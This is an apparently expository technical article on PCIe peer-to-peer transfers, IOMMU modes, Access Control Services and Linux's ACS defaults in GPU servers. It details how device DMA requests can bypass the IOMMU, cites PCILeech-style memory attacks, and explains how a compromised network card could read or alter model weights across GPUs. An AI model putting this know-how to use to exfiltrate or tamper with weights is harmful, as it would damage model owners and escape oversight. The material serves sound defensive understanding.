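# PCIe Peer-to-Peer Transfers, Access Control Services and GPUDirect: How Devices Bypass the IOMMU

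## What do the PCIe switch, the root complex and the IOMMU each do?

PCI Express (PCIe) is the standard that connects a computer's processor to devices such as graphics processors (GPUs), network cards and storage drives. These devices can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the computer's memory without the processor copying the data. A device can also send a DMA request to another device instead of to main memory, which is called a peer-to-peer request. AI servers use these requests to move data directly from a network card or drive into a GPU. This can weaken security, because the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), which checks devices' memory accesses, sits with the processor, and a peer-to-peer request may never reach it.

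### The parts of a GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX B200, a typical recent machine, contains two Intel Xeon processors with 56 cores each and eight B200 GPUs with 1,440 GB of memory in total. It also has eight network cards that each carry up to 400 gigabits per second, and ten solid-state drives that use NVMe, a storage protocol that runs over PCIe. GPU memory is separate from host memory, the ordinary RAM that serves the processors.

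PCIe arranges these parts as a tree, with the root complex at the top. Intel (2026) defines the root complex in its IOMMU specification as the hardware that connects the processors to the memory and I/O subsystems. In current servers it is part of the processor chip. Its PCIe connections are called root ports, and each leads either to a single device or to a PCIe switch. A switch is a chip with one upstream port towards the root complex and several downstream ports, each leading to a device or another switch.

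Each link in the tree connects exactly two parts and carries data in packets. Each read or write request carries the target address and a requester ID, a 16-bit number that identifies the sender. Eight bits give the bus, five give the device on that bus, and three give the function within the device, since one physical card can contain several functions. Configuration software assigns the numbers when the machine starts.

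A server with two processors has root ports on both, so some devices connect through one processor and some through the other. In the eight-GPU B200 server that the cloud company Vultr describes, four GPUs connect to each processor. For servers with its newer B300 GPUs, NVIDIA specifies eight 16-lane links to the GPU board, with connections spread evenly across processors and root ports.

A PCIe switch can be built into another device. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card contains a 48-lane switch that carries traffic between GPUs as well as between a GPU and the card. The card is therefore both a device in the PCIe tree and a branching point for other devices' requests.

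GPUs in these servers are also connected by a faster network outside the PCIe tree, which is NVLink in NVIDIA's machines and XGMI in those with AMD's Instinct accelerators. Most GPU-to-GPU transfers use it. Network cards still reach the GPUs over PCIe, as AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* notes for its own hardware, and so do NVMe drives.

### DMA and the reach of a device

DMA lets a device move data to or from memory itself, because copying every byte would leave the processor little time for anything else. The processor writes a buffer's address and length into the device's control registers. The device then moves the data and sends the processor an interrupt (a signal) when it finishes. For example, a network card writes each packet it receives directly into a buffer that its driver set aside earlier.

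The processor's memory management unit (MMU) translates each address a program uses and blocks access to addresses that do not belong to that program. A device's requests do not go through the MMU, as Miller, Henderson and Jelinek explain in *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*. The driver may intend the device to use one small buffer, but the PCIe request format does not enforce that limit, and the device's hardware or firmware can put any address into the packet.

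*Thunderhammer* (Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on memory from PCIe devices, explains that a malicious or compromised device can therefore potentially reach all of physical memory, steal data and inject code. Write access is at least as serious as read access, because an attacker who can change the operating system's code in memory controls the protections that the operating system maintains. The study used one of several commercial boards for PCILeech, an open-source project whose software reads and writes a target machine's memory over PCIe. As supplied, these boards work on machines with the IOMMU disabled, where they can read and modify all system memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page, on handing devices over to user programs and virtual machines, ranks DMA as a greater risk to system integrity than the other ways a device interacts with a computer.

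### Physical addresses and BARs

A physical address is a number that hardware uses to identify a location. Some physical addresses refer to RAM, while other ranges, called windows, belong to devices, so that the processor can control a device by reading and writing ordinary addresses. Each device has base address registers (BARs), which define where its windows lie. According to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026), a device has at most six BARs, and a window with a 64-bit address uses two of them. During start-up, the operating system reads the address in each BAR and works out the matching physical address for the processor to use.

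A window often exposes a device's control registers, where a write starts or stops some activity. It can also expose memory on the device. GPUDirect, NVIDIA's family of technologies for direct transfers to and from GPUs, depends on GPUs being able to expose their own memory this way.

Suppose a machine has 64 GB of RAM at addresses from 0 to 64 GB, and a GPU has a 16 GB window that starts at 128 GB. A write to address 20 GB changes RAM, and a write to address 130 GB changes GPU memory. The two packets differ only in the address. NVIDIA tells driver writers that a PCIe device issues reads and writes to a peer's BAR addresses in the same way as to system memory. A device that can choose its addresses freely can therefore access other devices as easily as RAM. Because DMA engines are controlled through registers, a write to the right window could even make the other device start a transfer.

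Miller and colleagues distinguish three kinds of address. Software on the processor uses virtual addresses, which the MMU translates to physical addresses, and devices use bus addresses. Bus and physical addresses are identical on simple machines, but on others an IOMMU translates bus addresses to physical ones. On those machines, before a driver gives a device a buffer, it requests an address the device can use from the kernel. The kernel sets up the IOMMU and returns that address, called an I/O virtual address (IOVA).

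### What the IOMMU checks

The IOMMU does for devices roughly what the MMU does for programs. In Intel's design, it is part of the root complex, next to the root ports. A server may have several IOMMUs, each responsible for the devices below its own ports. The IOMMU processes a request before the root complex works out which destination the address refers to.

The IOMMU first identifies which device sent the request. In the simpler of Intel's two table formats, it uses the bus number from the requester ID to pick one of 256 entries in a root table. That entry points to a second table, where the device and function numbers pick one of 256 entries, which points to the device's page tables. Software can give each device its own page tables or let several devices share them.

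The second step is to look up the address. Page tables divide memory into pages, normally 4 KB each. For a 48-bit address, the IOMMU uses four groups of nine bits to index four levels of tables with 512 entries each, and the last 12 bits give the position inside the page. A read goes ahead only if every entry along the way grants read permission, and a write likewise needs write permission from every entry. If an entry is missing or lacks the permission, the IOMMU blocks the request and records a fault.

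The IOMMU can map the same address from two devices to different physical addresses. In Intel's illustration, devices in separate domains (isolated environments with their own share of memory) both send requests to address 4000h, and the IOMMU directs one to physical address 3000h and the other to 6000h.

IOMMUs translated addresses before they provided this kind of protection. Red Hat's *Appendix E. Working with IOMMU Groups* describes how early IOMMUs let devices limited to 32-bit addresses reach memory above 4 GB, often through one small window that several devices shared. Conventional PCI, the predecessor of PCIe, did not label requests with their sender, so no unit could apply separate rules to separate devices until requests carried a requester ID.

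The IOMMU's protection also depends on each device putting its own ID on its packets. A device that used another device's ID would get that device's permissions. To prevent this, Intel recommends that software turn on Access Control Services (ACS) at the root ports. ACS is a set of optional PCIe controls over how ports route requests.

### Off, pass-through and translating

Whether the IOMMU confines anything depends on how the operating system has set it up. AMD lists three states for Linux systems.

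| State | Address in the device's request | What the device can reach through the root complex |
|---|---|---|
| Off | A physical address, which goes forward as it stands | All host memory, and other devices' windows where the platform forwards such requests |
| Pass-through | A physical address, which the IOMMU returns unchanged | The same as with the IOMMU off |
| Translating | An IOVA, which the IOMMU looks up in page tables | Only the pages that software has mapped for the device |

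In pass-through mode, the IOMMU is on and requests go through it, but it does not stop a device from reading memory. The output address equals the input address, and according to Intel's specification, the hardware does not check access rights and only rejects addresses too large for the machine. According to AMD, the IOMMU still remaps interrupts in this mode. That has some value, because a device on an Intel platform can otherwise generate interrupt messages with arbitrary attributes by writing to a reserved address range.

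The IOMMU confines a device only in the translating state, because it doesn't consult a list of what the device may use in the other states. A request for an unmapped page causes a fault. A network card in the translating state can write to the buffers that its driver mapped, but a request for any other address fails if it reaches the IOMMU.

The IOMMU's protection depends on its tables. If software maps all of memory for a device, the IOMMU will permit access to all of it. The IOMMU also keeps recent translations in a cache, so it may continue to apply an old permission until software clears the cached copy. Dumitru and colleagues cite Thunderclap, an earlier attack from devices on Thunderbolt (an external port that carries PCIe), which exploited IOMMU misconfiguration and could lead to leaked secrets and arbitrary code execution. In their own experiments, they sent very frequent requests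 to memory locations from a PCIe board and flipped bits in neighbouring rows of DDR3 and DDR4 memory chips. In principle, a device could use this effect to corrupt data outside its permitted pages without sending an address that the IOMMU would block.

Those attacks target an IOMMU that translates addresses, but AI servers often run without translation. AMD recommends pass-through mode for its Instinct accelerators. GPUDirect RDMA lets network cards and other devices read and write GPU memory, and NVIDIA's manual for it requires the IOMMU to be off or in pass-through mode because the transfers depend on every device using the same physical addresses. In either setting, the IOMMU confines none of the devices involved.

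### Requests that never reach the IOMMU

The IOMMU is at the root complex and can check only the requests that arrive there, however carefully its page tables are set up. A PCIe switch lies below the root complex. When a network card sends a request whose address falls in the window of a GPU under the same switch, the switch can pass the packet straight to the GPU. The root complex never receives it, so the IOMMU neither looks up the address nor records a fault. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PCI Peer-to-Peer DMA Support* page, the ACS settings decide whether a request can stay inside the switches. A peer-to-peer request that does reach an active, translating IOMMU is treated like any other. Intel requires the address to be translated first, and the destination to be decided only from the translated address.

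In AI servers, the exposed memory is valuable because it holds the weights of running models. Weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone who has a copy of them and knows the model's design can run the model. Large models do not fit on one GPU, so their weights are usually split across several. A device that can read the right window on each GPU could collect the pieces, and one that can write there could alter the model. Network cards are especially well placed to steal weights because they also have a connection out of the machine. GPU memory can also exceed the host's RAM. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix* on node configurations, a server with eight B300 GPUs has up to 2,304 GB of GPU memory and needs at least 2 TB of system memory, so at that minimum more than half of the machine's memory is on the GPUs, at the far ends of the PCIe tree.

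## How can one device reach another without passing the IOMMU?

Unless ACS settings prevent it, a request can bypass the IOMMU because a PCIe switch routes memory requests by address alone, without checking whether the sender should have access.

### How a switch chooses a port

When the machine starts, configuration software gives each downstream port an address window that covers the BARs of every device below the port. The upstream port gets a larger window that covers everything below the switch. Each port then follows a rule that PCIe inherited from conventional PCI. Requests for addresses inside a port's window go down through it, and requests for all other addresses go up, as Linux PCI maintainer Bjorn Helgaas explained in the discussion of Williamson's *pci* (2012), a proposed kernel change.

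A request from a device therefore goes back down through the downstream port whose window contains the address. If the address is outside all of the switch's windows, the request leaves through the upstream port towards the root complex. Devices on a conventional PCI bus shared the same wires, so nothing could stop them from reaching each other. In PCIe each device has its own link, so a request to a peer has to make what Williamson called a U-turn somewhere in the tree, and the hardware can stop it there.

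A request packet starts a read or a write, and a completion packet returns any result. A memory write request contains both the address and the data, and it is posted, which means that the sender gets no completion. A read request contains an address and a length, and the target returns the data in one or more completions.

PCIe routes requests by address and completions by requester ID. The target copies the ID from the read request into each completion, and each port compares the bus number in that ID with the range of bus numbers below it.

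### A write from a network card to a GPU

Suppose a network card and a GPU are below the same switch. The GPU exposes 128 GiB of its memory through BAR1, the window NVIDIA GPUs use for this purpose. The addresses below are invented and in hexadecimal, and the example leaves out the GPU's other BARs.

| Port of the switch | Leads to | Address window |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream port | Root port | 0x2000_0000_0000 to 0x2020_01FF_FFFF |
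| Downstream port A | Network card, on bus 5 | 0x2020_0000_0000 to 0x2020_01FF_FFFF |
| Downstream port B | GPU, on bus 6 | 0x2000_0000_0000 to 0x201F_FFFF_FFFF |

The network card writes to address 0x2000_4000_0000 with ACS off:

1. The card builds a write request with that address, its own requester ID and the data, and sends it over its link to port A.
2. The address lies outside port A's window, so port A passes the request up to the switch's internal bus.
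3. The address lies inside port B's window, so port B sends the request down to the GPU. It also lies inside the upstream port's window, so the upstream port does not forward it to the root port.
4. The GPU receives the request. The address is 0x4000_0000 bytes, or exactly 1 GiB, above the start of BAR1, and the GPU stores the data in the memory behind that point of the window.

A read request takes the same route. The GPU returns the data in completions that carry the card's ID, and because bus 5 is below port A, the switch sends them straight to the card.

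If request redirect is enabled at port A, then at step 2 port A sends the request through the upstream port to the root complex instead of to port B.

Without redirect, the write succeeds even if the IOMMU is translating and its page tables give the card no access to the address. *PCI* (Lu, 2022) describes the same bypass for any switch that lacks request redirect.

### When an IOVA lands in a peer's window

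When the IOMMU is translating, a request can also reach a peer by accident. An IOVA need not match the physical address it maps to, so the IOVA of a buffer in host RAM can equal a physical address in a peer's window. The switch receives the packet before the IOMMU does and routes it by the untranslated address, so it can send the request to the peer.

In the example, suppose the kernel sets aside a 4 KB buffer in host RAM at physical address 0x0012_3456_7000 and gives the card the IOVA 0x2000_4000_0000 for it. The IOMMU's entry for this IOVA is correct, but the card's write never reaches the IOMMU. Port B takes the request, and the GPU stores an incoming network packet 1 GiB into its window, while the buffer keeps its old contents. The card gets no completion for a write and the IOMMU never received the request, so neither reports an error.

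Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups* describes the same accident with a virtual machine's network card. The card's write goes to the host's disk controller because the IOVA it writes to matches the controller's physical address.

A hardware fault can have a similar effect without any IOVA. If an address becomes corrupted while a switch is holding the packet, the switch may send the request to the wrong device, which acts on it as though it were valid. *PCI Express Access Control Services (ACS)* (2005), the notice that added ACS to the PCIe standard, gives this as its first example. It was published by PCI-SIG, the industry body behind PCIe. In the invented address map, the host RAM address 0x0000_4000_0000 and the GPU address 0x2000_4000_0000 differ by a single bit.

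PCI-SIG's notice also gives security reasons for ACS, which was designed to guard against unauthorised requests as well as faulty ones. ACS can stop data from leaking between the functions of one card, and it lets the hardware validate every request between two devices, either on the way or in the root complex.

### How Linux keeps IOVAs out of these windows

Linux avoids the accident by not choosing such IOVAs. Murphy (2016), in *iommu/dma*, changed the part of the kernel that gives IOVAs to device drivers so that it leaves out the host bridge's windows, the address ranges that the root complex sends down to PCIe devices. Every BAR lies in one of these ranges. Murphy explained that a page table entry could not solve the problem because the access may fail inside the root complex before it reaches the IOMMU.

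The kernel leaves out the windows whether or not ACS is on. Jason Gunthorpe (2023), in *Question about reserved_regions w/ Intel IOMMU*, quotes Murphy's reason for this, which is that giving up some address space is simpler than working out which windows are dangerous. Little space is lost, since eight GPUs with 128 GiB windows take up 1 TiB, about 0.4% of the 256 TiB that a 48-bit address can cover.

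This protection doesn't extend to software that chooses its own IOVAs. QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, normally uses the guest's physical addresses as IOVAs, so the guest's RAM can overlap a window on the host. Murphy described such an overlap on Arm's Juno board in the discussion of Kolothum's *vfio/type1* (2018). A window for PCIe devices on that board starts exactly where QEMU places the guest's RAM. If a graphics card occupies that window and a virtual machine gets the whole group of devices, the guest's network card fails, because Juno's root complex doesn't support peer-to-peer requests and aborts the network card's requests before they reach the IOMMU.

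Kolothum's change was meant to make VFIO, the Linux interface that gives user programs and virtual machines access to devices, reject mappings at reserved addresses, which then included these windows. Eric Auger objected that this would break virtual machines on AMD's Seattle platform that had worked in most cases. Williamson replied that QEMU risks losing data if the kernel reports success for a mapping that doesn't work. Kolothum's *iommu/dma* patch later moved the exclusion back into the kernel's own DMA code, so VFIO no longer reports the windows to user programs. In 2023 Jason Gunthorpe still called this a problem for software that picks its own IOVAs.

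Murphy also noted that the x86 IOMMU drivers reserved only the ranges that devices occupied. Developers had debated whether that was safe, because someone could add a device or the system could move a BAR after the reservation.

These exclusions don't restrain a hostile device. As Williamson pointed out in the 2018 discussion, a list of usable addresses only informs the user, and a malicious user can still direct a device to any address unless the hardware prevents it.

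### How the position of the devices changes the route

How far a request travels up the PCIe tree depends on the lowest point that the two devices share. The table shows the route when request redirect is off.

| Position of the two devices | Where the request turns towards the peer | Does it reach the root complex? |
|---|---|---|
| Below the same switch | In that switch | No |
| Below two switches that share a root port | In the switch that joins the two branches | No |
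| Below different root ports of one processor | In the root complex | Yes |
| Below different processors | Beyond the first processor's root complex | Yes |

Some requests may never leave the card. In the 2012 discussion, Donald Dutile of Red Hat pointed out that a card with several functions could contain a hidden bridge that passes requests between them, and the operating system would have no way to stop it.

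Two switches can share a root port only if both are below a third switch or one is below the other. In the first arrangement, a card's request to a GPU under the other switch leaves the card's own switch through the upstream port, because no window in that switch contains the GPU's address. The third switch has a port whose window does contain the address, so it sends the request down to the other switch. A card can therefore reach every GPU below its root port without involving the IOMMU.

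Turning on request redirect in the lower switch alone does not prevent this, because the request was already going up and the upper switch would still send it back down. Helgaas and Williamson concluded that ACS has to be on at the root port and every downstream port along the device's path. The ports that matter are those above the sender. According to Jason Gunthorpe's *Fix incorrect iommu_groups with PCIe ACS* (2025), ACS limits where requests on a path can go but does not stop other devices from sending requests into it. In the worked example, redirect at port B would therefore not stop the card's write to the GPU.

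Devices below different root ports have no switch in common, so the request has to enter the root complex, and the processor determines whether the root complex forwards it. Under the PCIe specification, peer-to-peer requests should work below a common bridge, but routing between root ports is optional, as König (2019) explains in *PCI/P2PDMA*. Many root complexes support it, including those of AMD's Zen processors. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel therefore always permits peer-to-peer DMA that stays within the switches, but blocks routes through the root complex unless the processor is on a list of known-good hardware. König's change added Zen to that list. In April 2026, Logan Gunthorpe approved a proposal to add Google's own chips, which all support routing between root ports (*PCI/P2PDMA*, 2026).

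The list governs only what Linux sets up for drivers. If a device sends a request to a peer's address on its own, the processor's hardware determines what happens to the request.

When the devices are attached to different processors, the request enters the root complex of the sender's processor and must cross the link between the processors before going down to the peer. For a write from a card on one processor to a GPU on the other, the relevant IOMMU is the one above the card, not the one above the GPU.

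### Why reaching the root complex does not guarantee a check

NVIDIA's manual requires the IOMMU to be off or in pass-through mode for GPUDirect RDMA. In either case, the IOMMU does not restrict the request, and a root complex that supports peer-to-peer routing sends it to the GPU.

The order of steps inside the root complex also matters. A translating Intel IOMMU checks these requests because translation comes before routing, but the PCIe standard does not guarantee this order in general. In 2012 Williamson was unsure why developers assumed that a root port could not redirect a request before translation. Jason Gunthorpe (2025), in *iommu*, notes that Linux has historically made this assumption, and that the standard does not specify well enough how ACS should work at root ports. The Juno board's root complex acts on the untranslated address first, but this causes an error rather than an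 unchecked delivery.

Some devices can also obtain translations in advance through Address Translation Services (ATS), an optional PCIe feature. They then mark their requests as already translated, and an IOMMU that accepts such requests does not translate them again. Depending on the ACS settings, these requests may not reach the root complex. According to Romanovsky's proposed addition to the Linux documentation, a port can send them directly to the peer even when request redirect is on.

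When a request between two devices below the same switch is redirected, it has to leave through the root port it arrived on. According to *PCI/P2PDMA* (Bates, 2018), the PCIe 4.0 specification normally treats such a request as an error, but PCI-SIG's notice makes an exception for redirected requests. Logic in the root complex either sends the request back down or blocks it, and under the notice the manufacturer chooses how the logic decides.

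In late 2018 an engineer named Yu reported that, on a card with two processing chips behind one switch, transfers between the chips worked with ACS off and always failed with ACS on. A protocol analyser, which records the packets on a link, showed that the switch sent the requests up to the root complex, which discarded them. Bates (2019) replied in *How to force RC to forward p2p TLPs* that the IOMMU should translate such a request if it has an entry for the address, but that the platform might still be unable to send it back down.

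Discarding the request protects the peer, but it isn't an access check, because the root complex discards permitted transfers along with forbidden ones. Logan Gunthorpe (2018) knew of no root complex that could be made to return such requests to the peer, so his team turned ACS off between devices that needed to exchange data and added a Linux boot option that disables redirect only on chosen paths.

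## What does each ACS control do to a request?

PCI-SIG added Access Control Services (ACS) to version 1.1 of the PCIe standard as an optional feature, through a change notice issued in September 2005 and updated in October 2006. AMD and Hewlett-Packard sponsored the notice. Hardware that has ACS starts with all of its controls off, so it behaves like older hardware until software turns them on. Root ports, the downstream ports of switches and the functions of multi-function cards can have ACS. Single-function cards and bridges from PCIe to conventional PCI do not.

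Each port with ACS has a capability register, which shows the controls the port offers, and a control register, where software turns them on. Each control has the same bit number in both registers. In the table, "from below" means the packet is moving up the PCIe tree when it enters the port.

| Bit | Control | What the port examines | What the port does when the control is on |
|---|---|---|---|
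| 0 | Source validation | The bus number in the requester ID of each request from below | Rejects the request if that bus is not below the port |
| 1 | Translation blocking | The address type of each memory request from below | Rejects every request that isn't marked as untranslated |
| 2 | Request redirect | Whether the address of a request from below leads to another downstream port | Sends the request up instead of across to that port |
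| 3 | Completion redirect | Whether a read completion from below is going to a peer, and whether it allows relaxed ordering | Sends the completion up if it doesn't allow relaxed ordering |
| 4 | Upstream forwarding | Whether a packet from below has a destination below the same port | Sends the packet up instead of back down |
| 5 | Egress control | The port's own list of restricted peer ports | Blocks requests to those ports, or redirects them if bit 2 is on |
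| 6 | Direct translated P2P | The address type of each peer-to-peer memory request from below | Sends translated requests straight to the peer, whatever bits 2 and 5 say |

A switch's downstream port that has ACS must support all of these controls except egress control, which is optional. A root port with ACS must support source validation and translation blocking, but it needs request redirect only if it supports peer-to-peer traffic with other root ports. For example, the ACS register in Intel's datasheet for its 12th-generation Core processors lists no support for egress control or direct translated P2P, and its redirect and forwarding bits start at zero.

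### Checking the sender and the address type

Source validation stops a device from forging another device's requester ID to get that device's IOMMU permissions. In the earlier example, the network card is on bus 5 below port A, and the GPU is on bus 6 below port B. If the card sends a write that carries the GPU's ID, port A rejects the request because bus 6 is outside its range.

The port compares only the bus number, which is eight of the ID's 16 bits, so a request with the ID of another function on bus 5 would pass. Since a PCIe link connects only two parts, that function would normally be on the same card, but this still matters if the card's functions serve different users.

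Translation blocking depends on a two-bit field in the header of each memory request. The value 00 marks an untranslated address, and the IOMMU determines how to treat it. A device uses 01 to request a translation and 10 to mark an address as already translated, and 11 has no assigned meaning. When translation blocking is on (bit 1), the port rejects every memory request with a value other than 00. Devices below the port then can't request translations or send translated addresses, so ATS doesn't work for them. *PCI/ACS* enabled this control in Linux to help stop external devices from starting DMA with physical addresses that bypass the IOMMU.

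The standard calls a rejected request an ACS violation. For a rejected read, the port returns a completion with an abort status, so the sender can detect the failure. The sender gets no notice of a rejected write. In both cases the port records the violation and can signal the error to the root complex. PCI-SIG recommended that ports with ACS also have Advanced Error Reporting, a PCIe feature that can save the header of the offending packet. An administrator could then read the requester ID and address from the header.

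### Sending requests up to the root complex

In the earlier example, request redirect sends the card's write up from port A instead of across to port B. It never affects requests travelling down.

A redirected request can meet another switch on its way up. Suppose the switch with ports A and B is below port C of a second switch. Port A redirects the card's write, and the write enters port C from below. The GPU is also below port C, so the address lies inside port C's window, and the normal routing rule would send the request back down the link it came from. With upstream forwarding on, port C passes the request up instead. If the control is off, the standard doesn't define what port C does with the request.

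The same situation arises at the root port, because both devices are below it. With upstream forwarding, the root port treats the request as if the port itself had redirected it. Request redirect therefore works only if the root port and every switch on the way to it support upstream forwarding. Apart from this requirement, administrators can freely mix hardware with and without ACS, according to PCI-SIG's notice.

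These controls restrict only what the devices below a port can send, so keeping direct requests away from one GPU on a switch with eight devices requires the right settings at the other seven ports. The same applies to the functions of a single card. Jason Gunthorpe gives the example of a card with three functions, only one of which has strict settings. That function can't reach the other two, but they can still read and write its windows.

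### Choosing which peers a port can reach

Request redirect treats all peers alike, but egress control lets software choose which peers to restrict, using a list of bits called the egress control vector. Each port has its own vector with one bit for each port number, and a 1 means that requests to that port are restricted. PCI-SIG gives the example of an eight-port switch in which port 2 may send requests only to ports 3, 5 and 7. Port 2's vector is 01010010, with ones in positions 1, 4 and 6, counting from zero on the right. A port's bit for itself is always zero.

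A vector can have up to 256 bits, which the hardware stores in 32-bit words starting 8 bytes into the ACS registers. The bit for port *K* is bit *K* mod 32 of the word at offset 8 + 4 × ⌊*K*/32⌋, so port 37 corresponds to bit 5 of the word at offset 12.

What a restricted request does next depends on request redirect as well:

| Egress control (bit 5) | Request redirect (bit 2) | Vector bit for the target port | What happens to the peer-to-peer request |
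|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Either | Goes directly to the peer |
| Off | On | Either | Goes up to the root complex |
| On | Off | 1 | The port blocks it as an ACS violation |
| On | Off | 0 | Goes directly to the peer |
| On | On | 1 | Goes up to the root complex |
| On | On | 0 | Goes directly to the peer |

The last row is easy to get wrong because the vector starts with all bits at zero. Turning on egress control at a port that already redirects its requests therefore opens every direct path from that port until software fills in the vector.

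Blocking a request at the port is the only option here that doesn't depend on the root complex, because the request never leaves the switch. Linux doesn't use this option. According to Jason Gunthorpe's patches, the kernel can't yet enable the egress control vector.

### Letting translated requests through

Direct translated P2P serves devices that use ATS. The IOMMU has already translated the addresses in their requests, so sending those requests upstream would add delay and use link capacity. With bit 6 set, the port sends requests marked as translated directly to the peer and applies request redirect and egress control to all others.

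The port decides this from the address type field alone, which the sending device fills in. The port has no record of which translations the IOMMU issued, so it can't distinguish a genuine translated address from an invented one. Bit 6 overrides only bits 2 and 5, so a port that also has translation blocking on still rejects the request.

Using bits 2 and 6 together can also change the order in which requests arrive. If a device sends an untranslated write and then a translated one to the same peer, the first goes through the root complex and the second may arrive before it. PCI-SIG advised software to combine the two controls only where this can't happen or does no harm. It recommended the combination for systems that allow only translated peer-to-peer requests, where the root complex blocks every redirected request and so none arrives late.

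### What the root complex does with a redirected request

Redirected Request Validation is PCI-SIG's name for the logic that either sends a redirected request back down or blocks it. Under the notice, manufacturers choose how this logic makes that decision and how software configures it. The notice also warns that a root port's support for request redirect doesn't imply any particular level of peer-to-peer support, or any at all.

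The ACS settings in the switch only determine that the request goes up to the root complex, so the same settings can have different results on different processors. One root complex might check the request against the IOMMU's page tables and send it on, so a permitted transfer works but takes a longer route. Another might discard every such request, as in the case Yu reported in 2018.

Some root complexes offer an alternative that the notice calls request retargeting. The root complex sets aside address ranges for peer-to-peer traffic, and a device sends its request to an address in one of them. No peer below the switch has that address, so the switch sends the request up as normal. The root complex validates the request, replaces the address with that of the right device and sends it down. These transfers don't need request redirect, but a device that used the peer's real address would still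 take the direct route unless the ports above it redirected the request.

If the logic blocks a redirected request, the root port records the error and, if the request was a read, returns an abort. A switch port does the same when it rejects a request itself.

### Why completions need their own control

The ACS controls for requests don't affect completions, so a completion normally goes straight back to the device that sent the read, even when the read went through the root complex. This can break the PCIe rule that a read completion must not overtake an earlier write unless the completion allows relaxed ordering.

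Programs and devices depend on this rule to signal that data is ready. Suppose the GPU writes a result into a buffer on the network card and then sets a "done" flag in its own memory. The card reads the flag repeatedly, and when it finds the flag set, it sends the contents of the buffer over the network. If port B has request redirect on, the following can happen:

1. The GPU sends the result to the card as a write. Port B redirects it, and the write starts its trip up to the root complex and back.
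2. The GPU sets the flag.
3. The card's next read of the flag reaches the GPU, and the GPU returns a completion that contains the new value.
4. Port B sends the completion straight across the switch, and it arrives before the write does.
5. The card finds the flag set and sends the old contents of the buffer.

Both devices behave correctly, and neither reports an error. Completion redirect prevents the completion from passing the write by sending it up the same path. The root port must keep the completion from passing any request still in the validation logic, and then sends it down without another access check.

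Completion redirect also sends completions to the root complex and back, which adds latency and may congest the links and the root complex. This affects reads in particular, because their data travels in the completions. With request redirect alone, only the small read request takes the longer route. A write carries its data in the request, so request redirect is enough to send all of it through the root complex.

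Relaxed ordering avoids much of this. It is a bit in the packet header that lets the packet overtake others, and ports never redirect read completions that have it set. PCI-SIG strongly recommended that devices use relaxed ordering as much as possible. A device could use it to read large blocks of data and keep strict ordering for reads of flags, which are only a few bytes. PCI-SIG also advised software to leave completion redirect off if the overtaking is certain to do no harm, or if nothing redirects or retargets requests.

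### What Linux turns on

Linux first used ACS to protect systems that hand devices to virtual machines. Allen Kay of Intel wrote the original patch to stop a guest's device from reaching the address windows of other devices below the same switch, whether by accident or in an attack. The patch didn't work at first because, as Chris Wright explained in a follow-up, the kernel checked for a working IOMMU before it had finished initialising one, so it never turned ACS on. Wright added a function that the Intel and AMD IOMMU drivers call during start-up to request ACS.

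If an IOMMU driver is present, the kernel still turns on four controls at every port that offers them: source validation, request redirect, completion redirect and upstream forwarding. These are bits 0, 2, 3 and 4 of the control register, which together give the value 0x1D. The code in Vidya Sagar's *Extend ACS configurability* (2024) sets these bits without clearing any that the machine's firmware has already set. Without an IOMMU driver, the firmware's settings remain in place unless the administrator changes them with a boot option.

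Linux does this whether or not the machine runs virtual machines, and it doesn't change the settings at runtime, as Jason Gunthorpe confirmed in February 2026. Pass-through mode also uses the IOMMU driver, so the default settings still send peer-to-peer requests up to the root complex, even though the IOMMU doesn't confine them in that mode.

Kernel developers treat these four controls as isolation, for reasons given in a code comment. Source validation stops a device from using another device's requester ID. The two redirect controls keep requests and completions from going directly to a peer, and upstream forwarding keeps them going up past ports that also lead to the target. Unlike the other three, completion redirect mainly preserves the ordering that request redirect would otherwise break.

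Williamson added one function that checks the ACS settings of a single device and another that checks every step from a device up to a chosen point. Neither covers the inside of the root complex, and Jason Gunthorpe writes in his patch's comment only that "we hope" everything that arrives there goes to the IOMMU.

According to Jason Gunthorpe, the standard is unclear about what it means when a port doesn't offer a control. Linux makes the favourable assumption that a port without a redirect control always redirects, and developers add exceptions for hardware they know behaves differently. Linux doesn't make the same kind of assumption about egress control, which can't be on if the port doesn't have it.

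Some IDT switches have faulty source validation, so the kernel turns it off temporarily while it looks for devices. Patches under discussion in February 2026 would stop Linux from using source validation on these switches at all. Helgaas asked whether users would lose isolation without knowing it. Jason Gunthorpe replied that the kernel would account for the missing control when deciding which devices are isolated from each other.

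Linux turns on translation blocking only for ports that lead outside the machine, for devices it regards as untrusted, and when an administrator has disabled ATS. Williamson added the last case for virtual machines, where the hardware may be trustworthy but the driver that controls it may not be. Egress control and direct translated P2P are off unless firmware or an administrator turns them on. Because direct translated P2P (bit 6) is off, request redirect also sends requests with translated addresses up to the root complex.

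Sagar called the default strict because it allows no direct traffic between two functions, and noted that it often slows peer-to-peer transfers or stops them from working. The kernel can't determine the best settings for a given machine and workload, so Sagar's change added a boot option that sets each bit for chosen devices.

### The ACS Enhanced Capability

The original controls left some cases open. Request redirect covers requests to devices below another port, but a switch's ports can also have their own BARs, through which software reaches the switch's registers. The standard let each manufacturer decide whether redirect also covered requests to these BARs. Jason Gunthorpe pointed out in January 2026 that Linux had long assumed it did.

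Version 5.0 of the PCIe standard added the ACS Enhanced Capability to settle this. Bit 7 of the capability register shows that a port has it, and the control register gains these fields:

| Bits | Control | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | I/O request blocking | Requests from below that use I/O addresses, a separate and older address space from memory addresses |
| 8–9 | Downstream port memory target access | Requests from below to the memory windows of root ports or downstream ports themselves |
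| 10–11 | Upstream port memory target access | Requests from below to the memory window of the switch's upstream port |
| 12 | Unclaimed request redirect | Requests to addresses inside the upstream port's window but outside every downstream port's window |

The two-bit fields have the value 00 to let requests through directly, 01 to block them and 10 to redirect them.

Unclaimed requests are mainly a reliability problem. Suppose the upstream port's window in the earlier example extended another 32 MB, to 0x2020_03FF_FFFF, because the firmware had reserved space for a device that nobody installed. No downstream port would claim an address in that gap, and the upstream port wouldn't forward it because the address is inside its own window. If a virtual machine's network card used such an address for a buffer in guest memory, the switch would reject the request with an error. With bit 12 on,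 the switch sends the request upstream, where the IOMMU can translate it.

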